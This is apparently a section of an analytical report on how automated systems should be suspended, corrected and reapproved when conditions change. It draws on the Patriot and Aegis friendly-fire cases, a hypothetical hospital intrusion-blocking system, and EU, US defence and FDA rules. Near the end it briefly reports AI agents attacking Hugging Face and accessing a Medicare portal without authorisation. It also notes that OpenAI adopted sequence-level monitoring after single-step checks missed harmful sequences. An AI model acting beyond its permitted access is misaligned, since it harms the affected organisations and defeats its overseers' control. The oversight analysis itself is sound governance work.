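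### Did a changed threat environment cause the shootdowns?

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software "a poor match to the conditions" of the war. Largely automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, or roughly 4,600 friendly flights for each missile engaged.

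This ratio matters even if the classifier is very accurate. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on about one flight in 20,000. These shootdowns made up 18% of the US engagements because there were so few missiles to engage. If Iraq had instead fired 900 missiles and the coalition had made only 410 flights, the expected number of friendly aircraft shot down at the same error rate per flight would have been 0.02, and almost every engagement would have been correct.

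The hospital's blocking system would have the same problem. At approval, 83% of its blocks are correct. If hostile sessions were as rare as missiles over Iraq, the system would still block about ten harmless sessions a day but would catch an intruder only about once every five days. About 98% of its blocks would be wrong, even though its error rates had not changed.

However, the coalition could have foreseen this environment before the war, because it had planned the flights itself. White had listed Patriots among his top concerns in his last email home, according to UPI (2003). The Defense Science Board says Mode 4 had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Board remained puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Hawley had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper against trusting automated air defence too much. An investigator who read the paper after the war told him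 it had predicted everything that happened.

The evidence existed before the deployment decision, and a better gate could have used it to restrict the automatic mode or keep a battery without communications out of service. The shootdowns therefore do not illustrate the formal limit of deployment gates, which concerns changes that leave no evidence before the decision. In this respect, the case is more like the hospital's fault with older dialysis machines than the intruders on its maintenance connection.

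Equipment failures also explain much of what happened. The British inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement of the Tornado, so the broad criteria would not have led to that shootdown if the transponder had worked. But some transponders will fail in 41,000 flights, and the criteria and rules had to allow for that. IFF would have been less useful in the F/A-18 case if Hawley is right about the false track, because there was no real missile at that track to reply to a signal.

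During the war, after the first shootdown, commanders introduced the standby arrangement, which contributed to the second shootdown within days. They had changed how people and the machine worked together without checking whether the officers who gave the orders understood the new arrangement.

### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to request approval, so Hawley thinks the decision effectively removed Patriot from the fight. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

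Longer-term changes dealt with several of the faults:

| Fault in 2003 | Response |
|---|---|
| The Tornado's IFF failed without a warning | The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure |
| Batteries had poor links to other units | The Army added satellite radio at battalion level |
| The software misclassified aircraft | The Army improved how it identifies and classifies objects and matches tracks |
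| Two people in a van ran each engagement | The Army tested a larger Fire Coordination Center at the battalion |
| Crews trusted the classification | Trainees now learn how to query it |

Hawley (2007) reported that friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent" when the Army tested new software and the coordination centre in 2006. Ten years later he wrote that the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, but had not made training much longer. Crews still moved on before they became proficient, and similar errors occurred whenever a test departed from its script.

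### The comparison with Aegis

Hawley likens the Fire Coordination Center to the combat information centre on a Navy cruiser with Aegis, an automated system that controls the ship's weapons. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", in the Defense Science Board's words, whereas on an Aegis cruiser a larger team combines information from the ship's radar, data links and other units' reports, and a commanding officer is responsible for the decision to shoot.

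That arrangement gives people more chances to notice a mistake, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. The USS Vincennes, an American Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and Hawley complains that Patriot's developers ignored the lesson. In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, mistook a returning F/A-18F for an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second interceptor passed just behind another jet.

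TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes causes similar to those of the 2003 shootdowns. The cruiser's IFF and data link were unreliable, and the people on watch did not know that IFF was not working. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its strike group. Crew members ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The Navy later found that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

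A large difference from the Patriot shootdowns was that the Houthis had just fired cruise missiles and drones at the strike group, so a real missile was a plausible explanation for the track. The investigators still held that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the commanding officer, and that his team had failed to help him understand the situation. Without a count of all Aegis engagements, these cases can't show whether Aegis practice is safer than Patriot's.

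Friendly fire can also happen without an automated classifier. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was suspected of shooting down three American jets in March 2026. All six people aboard survived.

### From written rules to machine learning

Engineers had written down Patriot's criteria, so the British investigators could compare them with the Tornado's descent, find that they were broad enough to include it, and recommend narrower ones. A system that learns from examples, like the hospital's, has no written criteria to correct. If it mistakes a pump for an intruder, its provider may have to collect recordings of pumps, retrain it and test it again, and the retraining may change how it treats other devices.

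A model trained on enough recordings of aircraft returning to Kuwait might also have used differences that a broad written rule overlooked to tell a descending Tornado from a missile. But it would have depended on those recordings, so a new route or type of aircraft could have brought the problem back.

When threats are rare, many alarms can be false in both kinds of system, because the proportion depends only on error rates and on how many harmless cases there are for each hostile one. Either kind can also be affected by missing codes, a broken radio and a crew trained not to doubt the screen. Hawley expects the human problems to persist as the technology improves. His evidence comes mostly from one weapon, but the Gettysburg case supports him. The ship had newer equipment, a larger crew and 20 years of published lessons to draw on, and the crew still fired at their own aircraft.

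## Suspension and reapproval when conditions change

A hasty response can itself do harm, as when the standby arrangement contributed to the second Patriot shootdown. The hospital faces the same difficulty once intruders start using the pump manufacturer's maintenance connection, because it has to act within hours and a sound correction may take weeks.

### From an alarm to a decision

Suppose the hospital's random audits find two hostile sessions among 100 unblocked ones, which is enough to raise an alarm. The response then has five steps.

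| Step | In the hospital | Who needs authority | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the alarm | Ask the manufacturer which sessions its technicians made | The analyst on duty | An hour or two |
| Limit or suspend | Close the maintenance connection | The analyst, at any hour | Minutes |
| Identify the failed assumption | Compare the missed sessions with the threat model | The head of security, with access to the provider's engineers | Days |
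| Correct the design | Retrain the system, or change how technicians connect | The provider for the software, the hospital for its network | Weeks |
| Reapprove | Decide on new evidence whether to lift the limits | The leadership | One meeting |

The check is necessary because most alarms of this kind will be false if real changes are rare. Security experts in the earlier example put the chance of a new attack method at 30% a year, or about 1% in each ten-day window. The audit rule detects a real change in the first full window 81% of the time and raises a false alarm in 3% of ordinary windows. Only about 21% of alarms would therefore reflect a real change. If the audits had found at least three hostile sessions, the figure would be about 70%. Even when an alarm is false, staff should deal with the real intruders they have found, but they have no reason to rewrite the threat model.

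During the check, about 1.2 intruders an hour use the maintenance connection, so the hospital should set a time limit in advance. For example, if the manufacturer hasn't answered within two hours, the analyst closes the connection anyway.

The hospital should let more people impose a limit than lift one. An analyst who closes the connection by mistake causes a few hours' inconvenience, and the leadership can reopen it. If she could also reopen it, a technician with an urgent repair, or an intruder pretending to be one, might talk her into it at three in the morning. The hospital should also assure her that nobody will punish her for a reasonable false alarm, or she will wait for someone more senior to act.

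### When suspension causes harm

Switching off the whole blocking system would be the wrong response to this alarm. The system still catches about 20 of the 50 hostile sessions a day, and these would get through too. The leadership has judged a missed attack to be ten times as bad as a wrong block, so it can compare the options:

| Option | Hostile sessions missed per day | Harmless sessions interrupted per day | Daily harm, in wrong blocks |
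|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything running | 30 | 9.5 | 309.5 |
| Switch off the blocking system | 50 | 0 | 500 |
| Close the maintenance connection and keep blocking | 1 | 38.5 | 48.5 |

The last row counts each of the technicians' 29 daily sessions as one wrong block. Closing the connection remains the best choice unless losing one of those sessions is more than ten times as bad as an ordinary wrong block. That could be true on a day when all of a ward's pumps need urgent repair. The calculation also assumes the intruders don't immediately find another way in.

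Whether suspension helps depends on which error has increased. If the system had begun to cut off dozens of working pumps, switching it off would have stopped the harm, but when it misses more attacks, switching it off adds to the harm. The Air Force's restriction on Patriot launches had the same drawback, because it protected coalition aircraft but weakened missile defence.

A fallback can reduce the harm of suspension. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends an established arrangement, the Simplex architecture, for machines such as drones and self-driving cars. A capable learned controller runs the machine, and if a monitor detects unsafe behaviour, a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over. The hospital's equivalent might be a short list of fixed rules that lets each pump communicate only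 with the pharmacy and the nurses' station. These rules would block some useful traffic, but staff could predict their effects. The fallback has to be ready, and staff have to have practised using it, before a suspension.

Limiting the system also does nothing about harm already done. If the attacks began ten days before the alarm, about 290 hostile sessions have already used the maintenance connection. Some intruders may have copied records or left themselves another way in. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) makes the same point about AI agents: restoring an earlier configuration cannot undo an agent's irreversible actions outside the system. The hospital's staff therefore have to search the pumps and the record system as well as close the connection.

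### Finding the assumption that failed

The same alarm can have several causes, and each needs a different correction. The provider may have damaged the system with an update, someone at the hospital may have changed a setting, or attackers may have changed their method.

The provider's original test recordings can help the staff find the cause, although they didn't help in deciding whether to renew the approval. If the system still catches 95% of the hostile sessions in those recordings, neither the software nor its settings have got worse. The staff then run the newly discovered sessions through the system. If they all get low scores and all arrived through the maintenance connection, the likely cause is the assumption that only technicians use that connection.

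Someone then has to establish who relied on that assumption. The provider relied on it to choose training data. The hospital relied on it to set its stopping rule, and perhaps in deciding not to ask technicians for a second proof of identity. Other hospitals that bought the product may have made the same choices, but the provider can warn them only if this hospital reports what went wrong.

### A continuous assurance case

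The hospital can find a failed assumption faster if it wrote down its assumptions and the evidence that would count against each. A safety case, the structured argument for approval, can serve as this record if people keep it up to date while the system runs, which makes it a continuous assurance case.

| Claim | Evidence at approval | Runtime evidence that would invalidate it | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
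| The system stops at least 40 of 50 hostile sessions a day | The provider's tests | At least two hostile sessions in 100 random audits, confirmed by a check | Find the route and close it |
| A wrong block does not injure a patient before staff restore the connection | Drills with nurses and the analyst | A restoration that takes more than 15 minutes, or a new drug that needs faster dose changes | Require approval before blocking pumps |
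| Only technicians use the maintenance connection | The manufacturer's assurance | More sessions than the manufacturer's technicians made | Close the connection |
| The threat model covers likely attacks | Reports of attacks on hospitals | A report of a method that the threat model omits | Test the system against that method |

The hospital's original safety case omitted the third claim because everyone took it for granted. A monitor can't invalidate a claim unless someone has written it down. One way to find unwritten claims is to ask why the system treats each route and device on the network as harmless.

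A claim also loses its support when people stop collecting evidence for it. If the analysts skip the audits for a month, nobody has a current reason to believe the first claim, even though nothing contradicts it. Each claim should have an expiry date that only new evidence can extend, and a named person who has to act when the claim lapses.

Zheng and colleagues apply a similar idea to the parts inside a machine. For each learned component, engineers write a contract that states the conditions it needs, such as adequate sensor quality, and the properties its output should have when those conditions hold. If the conditions fail, the component should report "unknown" or "degraded" instead of passing on a confident guess. Zheng and colleagues also want engineers to number the versions of each contract and revise it along with the model, its training data, its area of use and the evidence from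 operation. The version numbers would let an investigator see which assumptions applied when a failure occurred.

Their work is a research agenda. Such contracts work best for conditions that a program can check, such as whether a camera is working. A program cannot check whether a technician's password has been stolen, so the hospital still depends on telephone calls and audits.

### Correcting the design and approving it again

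The provider can retrain the system on recordings of the new attacks, or the hospital can change the maintenance connection, for example by opening it only when a technician has booked a visit. Changing the connection is faster and doesn't depend on whether the system can tell an intruder from a technician, though a thief with access to the booking system could get around the change.

Lonkar sets out conditions for accepting a change to an AI agent that the agent itself has proposed. They suit a retrained blocking system equally well:

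- The engineers freeze the new version before anyone draws the cases for its final test, and nobody has used those cases to build it.
- It improves at least one chosen objective by a margin large enough to matter in practice, such as catching more intruders on the maintenance connection.
- It gets no worse, beyond a tolerance set beforehand, on any capability that the organisation wants to protect. For the hospital, these would include leaving dialysis machines alone.
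- It passes every mandatory check, such as limits on what it may switch off. A high score on the objective cannot make up for a failed check.
- It first runs on a small scale, with people watching.

The comparison for the protected capabilities uses a fixed reference version because small losses add up. Suppose the hospital accepted any update that increased the share of harmless sessions blocked by at most one percentage point compared with the previous version. Five updates could each pass this test and together raise the number of wrongly blocked sessions from 9.5 a day to 57. If the hospital instead compared each update with the version it originally approved, the second of these updates would fail.

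This standard requires a lot of evidence. Lonkar uses Hoeffding's inequality, whose allowance for chance is twice as large for paired scores as for a single error rate: √(2 ln(1/δ) / *n*). Suppose the old and new versions block the same share of harmless sessions in the test. The provider would need about 15,000 harmless sessions, or 16 days of the hospital's traffic, to show, with a permitted 5% chance of error (δ), that the new version is at most two percentage points worse. A bound designed for rare errors would require fewer sessions. Lonkar also requires a separate sample to check the person or system that does the scoring. The framework has been tested only in a stylised simulation, not on a real agent, and its guarantees do not cover arbitrary shifts after the test.

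Sixteen days would be far too long if intruders were still entering, but the hospital can wait because the maintenance connection is closed. A well-chosen limit therefore also protects the quality of the reapproval.

OpenAI did something similar when it paused its internal model for long-running tasks and later restored limited access with monitoring of whole sequences of actions. The choice of monitor suggests that OpenAI had wrongly assumed it was enough to check an agent's actions one at a time. A sequence can break a rule even if each step looks harmless, just as no single refusal revealed the research group's neglect of its students. By restoring only limited access, OpenAI also made allowance for failures that the new evaluations did not cover.

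The hospital's leadership should likewise decide again whether to approve, restrict or refuse the system. If it only asks whether the provider has fixed the fault, it may overlook that the manufacturer's assurance was wrong and that other suppliers have given similar assurances.

### The EU AI Act

The law can require some of these steps, depending on what counts as a trigger. Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires providers to have a high-risk system assessed against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and again after a "substantial modification". For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

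Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change to the AI system after its release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. When attackers adopt a new method, neither the system nor its intended purpose changes. On this wording, a changed threat does not by itself require a new conformity assessment, however dangerous it is.

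Other articles cover the changed threat:

- **Article 9** requires risk management throughout the system's life. The provider must evaluate new risks that emerge from monitoring data and adopt measures against them.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets overseers notice anomalies and bring the system to a halt in a safe state.
- **Article 26** requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think that such use may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.
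- **Article 72** requires the provider to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, so that it can evaluate whether the system still complies.
- **Article 73** requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities.

A new method of attack could also make a system non-compliant without any change to its software. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and a system that was secure enough last year may not be now. If it is not, Article 20 obliges the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. If the correction is a substantial modification, the provider also needs a new conformity assessment. A new attack can therefore lead to reassessment, but only after monitoring has detected the threat and somebody has decided to change the system.

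As an exception, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the first assessment. A provider could, for instance, plan to retrain on new attack recordings every month without a new assessment each time. This lets the provider respond faster to familiar kinds of change.

Under Article 73, a provider must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This preserves evidence and gives a provider who may want to repair the software at once a reason to report early. These rules do not apply to an attack method that has not yet caused serious harm.

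The duty to suspend in Article 26 fits the hospital's situation badly. It covers use of "that system" and does not mention cases where suspension does more harm than continued use. The stop in Article 14 has a similar weakness, because a system that keeps intruders out may have no safe state to halt in. A fallback that the provider has tested would help with both problems.

The hospital's blocking system would probably not be high-risk under the Act. The closest high-risk category is safety components of critical infrastructure, and the recitals exclude components meant solely for cybersecurity. Many AI tools that count as medical devices would be high-risk. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027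 to the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### US Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, whose 2023 text supplied the operating limits described earlier, comes closer than the AI Act to making a changed threat a reason for a new decision. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development and again before it enters operational use. A modified version of an approved weapon has to go through both reviews again if any of these differ so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval:

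- its algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments in which the military intends to use it
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures that the military expects from adversaries

Suppose an enemy learns to disguise ambulances as tanks, or tanks as ambulances, and nobody has altered the weapon. The expected countermeasures have changed, but the rule covers "modified versions" and, in a parallel paragraph, any "variant" of an existing weapon. Arguably, a new list of expected countermeasures makes the weapon a modified version, since the directive names countermeasures separately from algorithms. But the directive's flow chart starts when someone proposes a system for development or fielding, and a weapon already in service is past that point. It seems more natural to read the rule as not applying here, though the text does not settle the question.

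The requirements for monitoring are much clearer. Before fielding, the officials must verify that a system is in place to detect changes in the operational environment, the data inputs and the weapon's use, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The military service that owns the weapon must then determine when changes to its design or environment require more testing. If only the environment changes, the weapon can therefore be retested without the officials having to approve it again. If the testers recommend new software that differs substantially from the approved version, the officials must make a new decision.

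Commanders have a separate duty to use a weapon consistently with its testing and approval. This duty applies when a commander sends a weapon tested and approved for the desert into a city. It is less useful when the weapon stays in the same place but the enemy adapts to it.

The senior review does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the targets. It also does not cover supervised systems that destroy missiles or other materiel to defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery defending its own position would probably fall under that second exception. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and the directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities.

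### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, dates the order to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also puts it in early September. The January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version, so the department may have missed the deadline or finished an update without publishing it.

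In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego asked how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing, fielded weapons faster or curtailed human judgement. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The annual review would let officials check regularly whether the rules still fit the technology. But it covers the policy rather than each weapon, and a change in enemy tactics two months into the year wouldn't trigger it.

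The memorandum also tells national security agencies to ensure that, without the government's knowledge and approval, no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that missions depend on. This is understandable, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a tool in the middle of an operation. But a supplier may be the first to learn of a dangerous fault, because it sees reports from many customers. If suppliers cannot act alone, the government needs someone who can receive their warnings at any hour and has the authority to act on them. The memorandum defines "AI incident response", from detection to recovery, but no instruction in its public text uses the term.

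The military's targeting doctrine changed before the directive did. According to the Bloomberg report on NDTV, the April 2026 revision says that having AI initiate actions while humans monitor it would depart from current practice, in which a person initiates them. Such a shift could require a new approval. If a targeting system that now waits for an operator's choice began to select and engage targets by itself, it would become an autonomous weapon under the directive and would need the senior review unless an exception applied.

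The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for effects and timing. It says AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. The passages Bloomberg quotes don't specify any conditions that would require reassessing a system already in use.

By contrast, a memo on defences against drones, which Hegseth signed on 28 September, calls for fewer reviews. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use "unless a material change creates new risk". It is unclear from that wording whether a change in enemy drones counts as a material change. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, and anyone who rejects a request has to give a signed explanation,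 so refusing takes more work than approving.

There is a good case for speed here, because troops without a working defence can die while a committee deliberates. The memo also allows interim and time-limited approvals, which could force a second review if somebody enforces the time limit. Its exact terms may have changed, because *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth reissued what appears to be the same memo in November.

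All these rules rely on monitoring that may not take place. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment, and officials on six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). These results may not hold across the department, because some projects were at an early stage and the survey covered only ten of more than 300. Monitoring also requires staff, and the office responsible for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts in February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*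 (2026). The office's working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

### US medical devices

American medical device law separates changes a manufacturer plans from changes in the world around the device. A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make a major change to a device's intended use, or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed an exception called a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to its AI model, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

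For example, the manufacturer of a sepsis model could plan to retrain it every six months on recent patients, and to release the new version only if it met a stated accuracy at each of five hospitals. If a pandemic then changed the patients, the manufacturer could retrain the model under the plan. It could not use the plan to add a new type of data or to predict a different illness. Part of the reapproval therefore takes place before deployment, but only for corrections that someone foresaw.

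These rules don't require a new clearance if the patients change but the manufacturer doesn't change the model. The FDA then depends mainly on monitoring. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days of learning of them, or within five working days if they have to act to prevent substantial harm to public health. The FDA can also order a manufacturer to study certain higher-risk devices in use. If a model starts missing more cases of sepsis, there may be no reports for a long time, because staff tend to attribute the deaths to sepsis. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how manufacturers and hospitals could detect such a decline in performance.

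Cybersecurity is an exception, and the infusion pumps fall under it. The maker of a device that can connect to the internet must plan how it will monitor and deal with new vulnerabilities after release. It must patch critical ones as soon as possible, outside its usual schedule. A changed threat therefore obliges the maker to act even if the device has not changed. Most routine patches need no new clearance. The duty would cover a flaw in the pump's maintenance software, but it may not cover a blocking system bought from another company that had learned to treat the connection as safe.

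| Rules | What requires a new approval | What a changed threat alone requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A substantial modification of the system | Monitoring and updated risk management, then suspension or correction if the system presents a risk or no longer complies |
| Directive 3000.09 | A modified version or variant that differs substantially from the approved one, including in expected countermeasures | Monitoring and possibly more testing, with a new senior review uncertain |
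| US medical device law | A significant change to the device outside any authorised plan | Patches for critical vulnerabilities, and reports after harm |

This pattern is common for a practical reason. A manufacturer knows when it has changed its product, so an authority can easily tell whether it should have applied for approval. Threats change constantly and gradually, and a rule that required a new approval after every new attack method would overwhelm the assessors and could keep useful systems out of service. But leaving changes in threats to monitoring works only if the monitoring covers those threats as well as the system's own performance, and if it can send the case back to the people who gave the approval. The hospital can add the missing trigger itself by making its approval conditional on the claims in its assurance case.

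### Response delays in 2026

Organisations can take days or months just to discover or report what an AI agent has done, as two incidents in 2026 show. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. In the other incident, an agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the government received a report 84 days later, on 10 September.

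Neither case involved a change in outside attackers, so the dates do not measure how fast anyone responds to a new threat. The two periods also measure different things, because the nine days ended when the responsible company recognised its own agents' work, while the 84 days ended with a report to the authorities. For the 84 days, the start and end dates alone don't show how long it took anyone to notice the access.

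Those two kinds of delay would have very different consequences under Article 73 of the AI Act, because its reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of an incident. A provider that took 80 days to notice a serious incident and four more to report it could meet the 15-day limit. If it noticed on the first day and reported on the 84th, it would be at least 68 days late. A reporting deadline therefore does little to make providers notice incidents sooner.

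At the hospital, a nine-day delay would mean about 260 hostile sessions through the maintenance connection, and an 84-day delay would mean more than 2,400. The hospital could measure its own delay before a real attack by asking a tester to use the connection as an intruder would, without touching a pump in use. The head of security would record when staff noticed the tester, when they closed the connection and when the leadership heard about it.
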